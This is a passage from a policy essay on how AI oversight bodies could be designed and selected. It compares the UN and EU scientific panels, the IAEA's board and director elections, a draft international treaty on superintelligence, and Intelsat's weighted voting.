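The last two numbers in each row add up to *n* + 1, so making an action harder to force also makes it easier to block. The panel should therefore set each threshold according to whether wrongly taking the action or wrongly blocking it would be worse. A developer with a dangerous model would have to corrupt seven of the nine overseers to get it approved. A competitor could force a pause by corrupting three, but the delay would last two weeks, provided the same three couldn't renew it. ICANN's second site adds protection, because an attacker trying to stop the root key from being used would have to stop five volunteers at each site.

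This arithmetic assumes that an attacker has to reach each person separately. In January 2025 the president could dismiss the oversight board's members, so the White House didn't have to persuade or threaten them one by one. Nine AI overseers who owed their jobs to the same minister would be just as easy to reach.

People can also relax a threshold for good reasons. When the pandemic stopped the root key's volunteers from travelling in 2020, some mailed their keys to ICANN. Its staff used them to open the boxes while the volunteers watched by video. ICANN did this openly, and the internet kept working, but for a while the staff held keys that the system was designed to keep from them.

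### What the public can learn safely

Suppose an AI oversight board delays a model because the model can break into a widely used operating system. Publishing the test results would help criminals, but the board could still tell some people everything and give the public a partial account. The United States has tried most of the ways to do this in overseeing its intelligence agencies.

One approach is to tell a few legislators. Since 2024, twelve leaders and senior committee members in Congress have had the right to attend surveillance court hearings. The Justice Department then issued rules that stop them from taking notes, restrict what they may discuss with colleagues, and exclude them from parts of a hearing that involve protected information. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee complained about the rules in November 2025. Senator Jay Rockefeller had made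 a similar complaint in 2003, in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney after a briefing on secret surveillance. He said that he couldn't evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or a lawyer. Legislators need cleared technical staff and a way to bring a concern to their committee, because otherwise the government can say that Congress knew even though nobody in Congress could do anything.

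Delaying publication works for secrets that stop being dangerous. Once the maker of the operating system has fixed the flaw, the board could publish most of its reasons. A training method also loses its value as competitors catch up, but instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous for decades. Somebody has to decide when to publish. Critics, including a member of the privacy board, faulted that board for not seeking to declassify its report on XKeyscore, a National Security Agency search system. Just Security proposes requiring an AI overseer to ask for declassification. A fixed release date would be better still, and the government or developer would have to justify any extension.

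The board could also publish a summary and give the full version to people with clearance, as the privacy board's staff did in April. How reliable a summary is depends on who selects its contents. The staff's report does include the awkward fact that the FBI's searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. If people with different views receive the full version, any of them can object when a summary misleads.

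A final option is to publish the rules and keep only the facts secret. This is useful only if officials apply the rules they publish. An AI board could announce that it will block any model that lets a novice break into a major operating system, and withhold the test questions. The surveillance court did something similar after a company challenged an order to help with Section 702 in 2022 and won. The public later learned of the ruling but not the company's name. Congress then widened the legal definition of the companies that must help. Officials have assured the privacy board that they use the wider definition only for the kinds of service that the ruling had excluded. If so, the published rule is much broader than the one they follow, and the public has only their assurance that they follow the narrower one.

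### What rival states need to see

Foreign governments may also need to know who controls advanced AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if rivals believed that American AI would soon give the United States overwhelming military power. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. The United States could reduce that risk by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' existence, but it can only reassure rivals with limits they can see.

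Under one part of the proposal, the government could give senior military and political posts to officials whose careers show respect for other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest think this would be weak on its own, because foreigners may not know an official's record, and someone who has always been cautious may change once they hold far more power than anyone before them. If the officials were anonymous, their appointment would do nothing to reassure a rival.

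The other part concerns secret programmes. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive weapons through Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can waive some of the normal reporting on them. Only the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff of each relevant committee learn about a waived programme. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They would also tighten the law on covert action. A president must normally tell the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight congressional leaders, the "Gang of Eight", or tell the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. Congress could replace that phrase with a deadline and require the president to inform the armed services and foreign affairs committees as well.

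These changes would be useful to Americans, but it is much less certain that they would reassure a rival. Telling Congress about an operation doesn't give it a veto, and Patell and Guest admit that American voters may not punish a leader who breaks a promise to an adversary. New rules for AI weapons might even make a rival think that such weapons were close. A rival also can't check for a laboratory it doesn't know about, which is the kind of gap that international inspectors try to close.

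Publishing the names of those in charge also tells a hostile state whom to bribe or threaten. A high threshold reduces that risk. If seven of nine members must agree, a state that knows all nine names would still have to corrupt seven people. But rivals would also have to believe that the government couldn't bypass the panel. Patell and Guest mention the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, which stop an officer from firing one without authorisation but don't restrain the military as a whole. A panel whose members the president could replace overnight would have the same limitation.

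## Scientific panels appointed by governments: the United Nations and the European Union

Foreign governments have little reason to trust AI overseers whom an American president can replace. The United Nations has tried to give every government some part in choosing them. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed 40 members from around the world to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses evidence about non-military AI, but it can't tell governments what to do or inspect a developer's models. A single institution selects the members of the European Union's scientific panel, but they can formally warn a regulator about a dangerous model.

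### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The resolution that created the UN panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), splits the choice in two. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The resolution also limits whom the Secretary-General can pick:

- Members need outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and the list must balance regions and genders.
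- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.
- Employees of the UN system can't serve.
- Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so after they join.
- Governments may nominate people, and the Secretary-General must give these nominations "due consideration".

Members serve as individuals and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. UN rules of conduct apply to all members, but the resolution contains no procedure for dismissing one. The Assembly can reconsider the whole panel when it reviews its digital agreements in the session that begins in September 2027.

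The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the cultural agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, announced his list of 40 people on 4 February 2026, as IISD reported. There had been roughly 65 applicants for each place. The list had 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. Only China, Germany and the United States had two members each.

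### One vote on forty names

The United States did not try to stop the panel when the General Assembly created it in August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the resolution creating the panel passed by consensus, while the American delegate demanded a vote on a different resolution at the same meeting. Six months later, the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

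The United States objected mainly to the UN having any role. Its delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote and said these countries needed a fair say in how the world governs AI. Spain's delegate answered that AI requires rules "that no State can build by itself".

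The United States also complained about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, Newsday reported. Guterres pointed to the review by the three UN bodies. This is only a partial answer, because although the UN has published the criteria and the number of applicants, its *FAQ* does not explain how the reviewers chose 40 people from 2,600, or how much a government's nomination helped.

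Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, saying his links to Russian institutions were a possible conflict of interest. The UN's summary of the meeting records no reply. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a large state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The resolution requires members to disclose such jobs but does not bar them from having them.

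States voted on the list of 40 names as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov alone. A government that objected to one name had to approve the whole list, reject it or abstain. Mexico's delegate regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the entire list.

Separate votes on each member would have let the Assembly reject someone with a serious conflict of interest, but they would also have let governments punish scientists for their nationality or opinions. The panel has members from both Iran and Israel, and one of its co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa, has said that the Philippine government used to try to jail her. A single vote on the whole list protects people like Ressa as well as badly chosen members, and it gives most of the power to whoever writes the list.

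### Geography and expertise

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, but the two countries have only four of the panel's 40 seats, and no member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. This membership would be strange if the panel's job were to test those models.

The panel's job is to summarise research on subjects as different as farming, child safety and cyberattacks, so a varied membership is a form of expertise. A panel of Californian engineers might never have looked for the errors in machine translation into Tigrinya that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described in its first report. Between 7 and 9 million people speak Tigrinya in Eritrea and Ethiopia. One system turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a message telling a patient what a drip had contained.

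The nationality rule is a rough guide to whose experience the panel includes. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, the members from Iran, Senegal, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all work at American universities, and the Italian member is chief scientist at the American software company Salesforce. Their backgrounds may give them different views from their colleagues', but they depend on American employers and research money. Princeton University employs two members, the limit for one affiliation.

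That limit does little to control the industry's overall share. It stops Google from having three employees on the panel, but it allows Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce to have one each, as they do. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries when the UN was designing the panel, doubts that it can stay free of the industry's influence. He notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that some of the large American companies employing panel members have been accused of suppressing their staff's unfavourable research. The case for including these members is that they know how companies build and use AI, but the panel could get much of that knowledge by interviewing them, without giving them a say in its conclusions.

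### Keeping governments at a distance

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. By Oweke's account, the developing countries wanted a modest role in guiding the panel and a bigger one in nominating its members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They never agreed on detailed working rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules.

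In the older scientific panels on climate and biodiversity, by contrast, member governments set the rules, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), they go through the summary line by line. This involvement makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets governments weaken them, and a full climate assessment takes six or seven years.

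Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, sought a compromise between rigour and political support. Their submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed an advisory council that could change a report's wording if two-thirds of its members agreed. The council would also have approved the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. A single government could not have blocked a finding, as it can when consensus is required, but a two-thirds majority could have rewritten it. The Assembly did not adopt the idea, and the UN says the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval.

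Because the panel is independent of governments, nobody else checks its text, which makes its own rules more important. In February the British delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures. In June, when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly, Britain asked whether the panel would publish its methods. The co-chairs described some of them but did not answer the question, according to the machine-generated record in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

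The process they described sounds sensible. Members divided themselves into seven working groups and could all read one another's drafts and attend one another's meetings. At the end, each member could sign off on the report or have a disagreement recorded in it, so nobody could veto the majority's view. No member had a disagreement recorded. Ressa added that members update their disclosures of interests and that the panel restricts who can see its documents.

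The report that followed briefly describes the process but includes no rules of procedure. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate review that Britain commissioned and that has published its principles and procedures. So Bengio knows how to publish such rules, and there is no obvious security reason for the UN panel not to do so.

The panel's funding and staffing raise similar questions. The panel relies on voluntary contributions, and in its report it thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose money comes from the technology industry. Under the resolution, contributions should be public, but the report lists no amounts. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which helped to review the candidates, now coordinates the panel's secretariat, although Oweke writes that governments had been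 unwilling to give it that role. As a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on the report's content and to the United Nations University on administration.

### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it met in Madrid for three days and held more than 60 meetings online. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with what AI can do. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need good evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it.

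Ressa told the Assembly that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree move towards the middle. Such a report is useful to a government that wants to know what hardly any expert disputes, but less so to one preparing for a disaster that only a third of the members think likely, since it doesn't show how many members hold each view. According to its disclaimer, the members broadly agree but don't each have to endorse every point, and a reader can't tell which points some of them doubted.

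The strongest published criticism came a week later from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that outsiders could not check for it because the panel had published neither a clear method nor its members' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Dignum was not hostile to the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

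Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The criticism is fair, but the panel had few alternatives. Under the resolution, it must synthesise existing research and has no right to demand data from companies, so it mostly has to work with what developers and the evaluators they invite choose to publish.

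The ban on recommendations frustrated reporters at the launch. One asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine models before their release. Another observed that climate scientists had spent years describing a problem without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel, and that mixing truth with preferences distorts it, according to UN Transcripts. Recommendations are supposed to come instead from the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others that the same resolution created.

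The division makes sense, but it can't be as clean as Bengio suggested. A panel that makes no recommendations still has to decide which dangers to put first. Tucker and colleagues thought the report gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and noted that these are the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Those risks may well deserve the space, but the choice depends partly on how much weight to give a small chance of disaster against harm that is already happening. Dahl thought experts had no special right to make this sort of judgement.

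The non-military rule also leaves gaps. The report does not discuss autonomous weapons. It considers the misuse of chemical and biological technology by terrorists and criminals, but treats military misuse as outside its mandate. The same model could help an army or a terrorist group, so coverage depends on who might use the technology rather than on how dangerous it is. The panel will not tell a government whether a rival's army is close to a decisive advantage.

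### Europe's panel and its alerts

The EU's scientific panel was designed to help enforce the EU's AI Act. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the Act. The Commission selects the experts without a vote by any parliament or assembly, and in June 2025 it invited applications for up to 60 places. Like the UN, it must ensure a fair balance of genders and countries, but the Act is much stricter about ties to industry.

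| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size and term | 40 members, three years | Up to 60 members, two years, renewable |
| Who chooses | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
| Ties to AI companies | Allowed if the member discloses them | Members must be independent of every AI provider |
| Declarations of interests | Required, with no duty to publish them | Public |
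| Main power | To publish assessments of existing research | To advise the AI Office and send it alerts |

The UN panel has members from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, whom the European panel's stricter rule would bar. The drawback of that rule is that it excludes many of the people with recent experience of building frontier models.

If the European panel suspects that a new model could, for example, help novices break into power stations, it can send the AI Office what the Act calls a qualified alert. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can also send one if it thinks a model belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk, which carries extra duties. The Commission informs a board of member states' representatives and may then demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce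 the risk or withdraw the model from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf, an option the UN panel doesn't have.

An alert obliges the Commission to do very little, however. The Act says the Commission "may" use its powers after receiving one, so it can also do nothing. The Act does not require anyone to publish alerts either, so the lack of a public one would not prove that the panel had sent none. If the Commission ignored a warning, Europeans might find out only after an accident. A duty to publish each alert within a few months, with dangerous details removed, would make it much harder for the Commission to ignore one quietly.

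The Commission also decides whether experts get a second term. It wants European companies to adopt AI and investors to build data centres, so an expert who sends it unwelcome alerts might reasonably worry about not being reappointed. A single, longer term would remove that worry. The UN panel has less of this problem because no single official controls its members' seats, though a member who wants to return in 2029 will need to be on the next Secretary-General's list.

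### Does acceptance depend on weakness?

Broad selection may win acceptance only for a body with little power, which would explain the 117 votes. Some evidence supports this. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June, more than 30 delegations spoke and nearly all praised the panel, but several also reminded it of its limits. India asked for strict adherence to the mandate, and Russia wanted the panel to keep to non-military uses. China hoped for practical recommendations, which the panel isn't allowed to make.

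This goodwill might disappear if the same 40 people could block a model by a simple majority. Twenty-one votes would be enough, and the four American and Chinese members could not prevent it even if they voted together. Countries without a leading AI developer might welcome that, but the United States would almost certainly refuse to be bound or insist on a veto. Broad membership makes the panel attractive to most governments as an adviser, but it would make the panel unacceptable as a regulator to the United States and China, whose companies matter most.

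But the sceptic's claim is too strong. The panel has almost no power, yet the United States, whose cooperation would be most valuable, still rejected it. The United States objected mostly to the UN's involvement, and a better choice of members would not have changed that. The IPCC cannot enforce anything either, but governments still insist on approving its summaries, probably because people can use its findings to demand expensive policies. Governments can therefore want control over a body that has only influence. States have also accepted some agencies with inspectors, though these usually answer to boards on which governments sit.

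The European panel has more power than the UN panel, and its authority depends less on drawing members from many countries. Elected members of the European Parliament and national governments passed the law that created it, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. This is a sounder basis for coercive power than a balance of nationalities, but it exists only because EU countries had already agreed to share a legislature and a court, and the UN has no equivalent.

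The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly will review the panel after that. The review could test the sceptic's claim better than the February vote did. If someone proposed giving the panel the power to demand documents from developers, the result would show how much of the panel's support had depended on its lacking that power.

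## An international agency with inspectors: the IAEA and proposed AI treaty bodies

Unlike the UN's scientific panel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material into weapons. Sam Altman and others have named it as a model for AI. In 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, drafted an AI treaty that provides for a council, a director-general and inspectors. No government has adopted it.

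### The veto dispute of 1946

States are reluctant to submit to a body whose decisions they cannot block, but giving them a veto may prevent it from acting when it matters most. Governments first ran into this problem in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

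Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions. Baruch insisted, as a condition, that no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the atomic rules. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to keep the veto and wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first.

Both sides had good reasons for their positions on the veto. The Soviet Union could have used it to block any penalty after building a bomb in secret. But without it, the Soviets would have depended on the goodwill of a majority that usually sided with Washington, while the Americans kept their bombs until the new system was ready. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

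Dean Acheson's committee had prepared an earlier version of the plan without Baruch's condition. Acheson thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because no vote could punish a great power unless other countries were ready to go to war. The commission also argued about how much inspectors could see and what they could measure. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the negotiations over the IAEA's Board, Mayhew (2026) describes six years of nearly fruitless debate before the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

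### How the IAEA got round it

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in 1953 that would spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and check that countries did not use its help to make weapons. The Statute of the IAEA gives no country a veto over the agency's decisions. Each member of its Board of Governors has one vote, and the board decides most questions by simple majority.

The great powers could accept this because the Board can't do much to them. An inspector who finds a violation reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board tells the country to correct the violation and informs all the member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the country refuses, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for its materials back, and the member states can suspend the country's privileges by a two-thirds vote. Anything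 harsher is up to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

The strongest states also avoided most of the inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have let inspectors into some civilian sites voluntarily. The IAEA therefore never had to work out how to inspect a great power against its will, a problem Baruch had failed to solve. An AI agency would have to solve it for both the United States and China.

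### Thirty-five seats

The Board has 35 members, which are governments, and the Statute provides two ways to join. The outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, and adds the most advanced state in any of eight regions that has none among the ten. This currently produces 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22:

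- Latin America gets five, Western Europe and Africa four each, and Eastern Europe three.
- The Middle East and South Asia share two, while the Far East gets one, as does South East Asia and the Pacific.
- The last two seats move among groups of these regions.

Elected members serve for two years and then have to step aside for a term. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board itself can designate them again without limit. Iran has complained at the General Conference about their "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Iran is not a neutral critic, since the Board has often censured it, but the description is accurate.

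Governments have argued about seats on the IAEA's Board since before the agency existed. Mayhew quotes an Indian delegate who warned in 1956 that domination by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation" for the atomic age. Belgium, which then produced uranium, replied that there would be no agency without the producers and that they had a right to seats. India received a designated seat on the first Board as the most advanced state in South Asia.

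In 1961 the IAEA's General Conference approved two more elected seats on the Board, mainly to improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East, but elected no African country at the same meeting. Britain suggested letting two African states join the Board's discussions without a vote. Ghana and Tunisia accepted, although some Board members called this "second-class membership".

The rules are very hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved an expansion of the Board to 43 members, but two-thirds of all member states must formally accept it. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so. Acceptances have come at fewer than two a year. Even at two a year, the expansion would not take effect until about 2051, and the number needed rises whenever a new country joins the agency.

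The expansion also requires a list that assigns every state to a region, and states have not been able to agree on one. Arab states, for example, opposed putting Israel in the Middle East. A country that no regional group will accept can't stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, was in this position for more than 30 years before the Far East group admitted it in 2025, and twelve states are still waiting to join a group.

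An AI agency that copied these rules would need to decide which states were the most advanced in AI. Judging by the quality of models would favour the United States and China, while judging by control over the chip supply would favour Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that chip factories depend on. The Dutch could repeat Belgium's argument, and they are already resisting a new American measure to limit China's access to chips, according to The National. Reserving a seat for the most advanced countries would also reward governments for speeding up their AI programmes, even though the agency may want to slow development down.

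### Electing a Director General

The Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the approval of the General Conference. The Statute sets no limit on the number of terms, and Sigvard Eklund held the post for 20 years. Under the Statute, most Board votes need only a simple majority, but the Board can decide that a particular question needs two-thirds, and it does so when choosing a Director General. With 35 members on the Board, a candidate needs 24 votes, so any 12 members can block a candidate by refusing their support. The 13 designated members could therefore block a candidate on their own, and the 22 elected members would need the support of at least two of them to appoint anyone.

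Yukiya Amano died in office in July 2019, and the Board took four ballots to replace him. The IAEA (2019) published the totals after each meeting. The candidates were Rafael Grossi of Argentina, Cornel Feruta of Romania and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso.

| Ballot | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Members backing nobody | Grossi's distance from 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
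| 2 | 16 | 17 | Out | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | Out | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 | Out | 1 | 0 |

Feruta led the second ballot by 17 votes to 16. That would have made him Director General under the Statute's ordinary rule, which requires a majority of members present and voting, although some members might have voted differently if a simple majority had been enough. In the third ballot, Feruta received 14 votes, still two more than needed to block Grossi. In the fourth, Feruta lost four votes and Grossi gained four, which gave Grossi exactly the 24 he needed, as the IAEA announced.

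*Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA* (Webb and Kimball, 2019) describes the threshold slightly differently, as two-thirds of the members who vote. Eghtesad Online's *Argentina's Grossi to Head IAEA* reports that one member abstained in the last ballot. Under this threshold, 23 of the other 34 votes would therefore have been enough. If one more member had stayed with Feruta, the Board would have had to decide which threshold applied.

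A supermajority requirement forces candidates to win over some of their opponents' supporters, and a Director General who later accuses a country of cheating will need wide support. The United States and Brazil backed Grossi early, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog picks Argentina's Grossi as next chief* reported, but each had only one vote. Even with American support, Grossi was nine votes short at first. The Board voted in closed meetings and published only the totals, so the public can't tell which governments changed sides or what anyone offered them. The General Conference could in theory have rejected Grossi, but diplomats treated its approval as a formality.

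The Statute contains no procedure for dismissing a Director General. It places the office under the Board's "authority" and "control", but whether that includes the power to dismiss is open to argument. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of another inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, partway through his second term. The organisation's member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A year later an international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but his successor was already in office. An AI agency's charter should list the grounds for removal and let a court hear the case before a successor is appointed.

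### What inspectors may tell

The Director General appoints the agency's staff, giving priority to competence and integrity, then to a wide geographical spread and the contributions of member states. The staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Member states share the cost of inspections on a scale based on the UN's, and a country that falls two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. These rules require governments to support the agency, whereas a developer can stop inviting METR whenever it likes.

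Countries have some say over who inspects them. The agency must consult a country before it assigns inspectors there, and under most safeguards agreements the country can refuse particular people. Iran used this right in 2023 to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

Inspectors must not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work. They can still report a violation, and the inspected country can't edit the report the way Anthropic could edit METR's. But the Statute doesn't require anyone to publish inspection results. In Bovens's terms, the inspectors answer to a forum of governments, and the public learns what those governments decide to release or leak.

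Confidentiality would be harder to protect in AI inspections than in nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors mostly measure and count material, whereas an inspector who reads the code for training a new model might learn a method worth billions of dollars and could remember it without copying anything. The Statute sets no waiting period before former inspectors can work for a company whose secrets they have seen. An AI agency would need one, because developers could offer its inspectors far higher pay.

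### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the level at which the July version of the FRONTIER Act began to cover developers. Smaller runs would need permission only if they used at least 10^22 operations. To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would also restrict some AI research and put all large groups of AI chips in monitored buildings.

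An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training plans and proposing changes to the limits. The council has little in common with the IAEA's Board, although the draft compares the two.

| | IAEA | Draft superintelligence agreement |
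|---|---|---|
| Governing body | 35 states | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| How it decides | Usually by simple majority | By consensus |
| Choice of the head | The Board appoints and the General Conference approves | The Council appoints |
| Term of the head | Four years, with no limit on renewal | Four years, renewable once; the Council can recall the head earlier |
| Who pays | All member states | The members of the Council |
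| Role of other states | Elect 22 Board members and approve the budget | May join the Council's debates if it invites them |

The case for giving the United States and China so much power is that frontier AI comes mainly from them, so both have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let everyone else continue, another country would probably overtake them within a couple of years. Together, the two have enough influence to bring in or restrain the rest. A small council can also change the rules quickly. Neither government would trust an international body to catch the other cheating, so the treaty protects each one's right to use its own satellites and intelligence services.

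### Who can veto whom

Either government can block any decision of the Council or the Technical Body, and the Director-General can't overrule either government. Choosing a Director-General also takes both votes. A deadlock on the IAEA's Board ended when four members changed their votes, but a council of two has no undecided members to persuade, and the draft does not specify who would run the Technical Body during a deadlock. Dismissal apparently needs both votes too, so if China thought the Director-General favoured the United States, it would have to get American consent for a dismissal or wait for the term to end.

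The Director-General does have one strong power. If a delay would be dangerous, he or she can immediately change the limits on training, on unmonitored chips or on research for 30 days. Suppose a new technique makes runs of 5 × 10^23 operations dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 10^23. After 30 days the old ceiling returns unless both governments approve the new one. The draft is unclear about whether either government could veto the change before the 30 days are up, and whether the Director-General could issue it again.

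Deadlock is safer under this treaty than under Baruch's plan, because the ban is already in force and a single veto can stop the Council from relaxing it. But an unchanged ceiling becomes less strict over time. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. At that pace, a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve after two years what takes about 9 × 10^24 today, more than twice the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they didn't fully work, one government could stop the Council from lowering the ceiling by withholding its consent.

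The weakest point is the challenge inspection, a visit to a site where one country suspects another of cheating. The Council approves these inspections by consensus. Read literally, that rule would let China or the United States block an inspection of its own data centres, which is the kind of veto Baruch was trying to rule out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for these inspections, has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. For a council of two, the equivalent would be to let either government order an inspection and require both to cancel it. The rule might still not be enough, since no state asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

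Scher and colleagues' partial answer is that the agency isn't the main protection. If China blocked an inspection, American intelligence would still be watching, and the refusal would itself be suspicious. The treaty's members could then impose sanctions or directly disrupt the project. This is close to Acheson's view in 1946. The agency can provide evidence and time, but whether anyone stops a great power depends on what the other great power is prepared to do.

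### A shared project with weighted votes

Countries could instead build advanced AI together and share control of it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a version of this in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

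Intelsat gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. Under its first agreement, in 1964, the American member held 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed 73.5%, which was the largest member's share plus 12.5 percentage points. The other members could therefore pass nothing without the United States, but to pass an important decision the United States needed the support of partners holding about a third of the remaining votes. Permanent rules in 1973 capped any one member's votes at 40%.

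This arrangement gives smaller countries much more influence than a guest's place at the Executive Council, because they have votes and the leading country needs some of them. They also get a share in what the project produces. The arrangement works less well for a rival such as China, which would have no reason to accept a minority share in an American project where the other members could always outvote it. China would probably carry on with its own project. A shared project among allies would still leave two sides racing unless the allies also made a deal with China.

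Scher and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that nobody yet knows how to make superhuman AI safe, whether in an international laboratory or a private one. They accept a monitored global project as a possible way to resume development once safety research has a good record. A treaty could therefore begin with the two vetoes and adopt weighted votes when development resumes.

### The countries without a seat

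About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Under the draft treaty, their governments could join and follow the rules but could not vote on them.

A university in Nairobi that wanted to train a medical model using 10^23 operations would have to show the Technical Body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to visit the site and approve the run in writing. Either could refuse, and the draft's article on training doesn't require them to give reasons. The Technical Body could exempt medical projects, but either government could veto the exemption. If Kenya stayed out of the treaty, members would cut off its supply of AI chips. The American and Chinese governments would have to submit their own training runs to each other, which provides some protection against abuse, but not for a project they both disliked.

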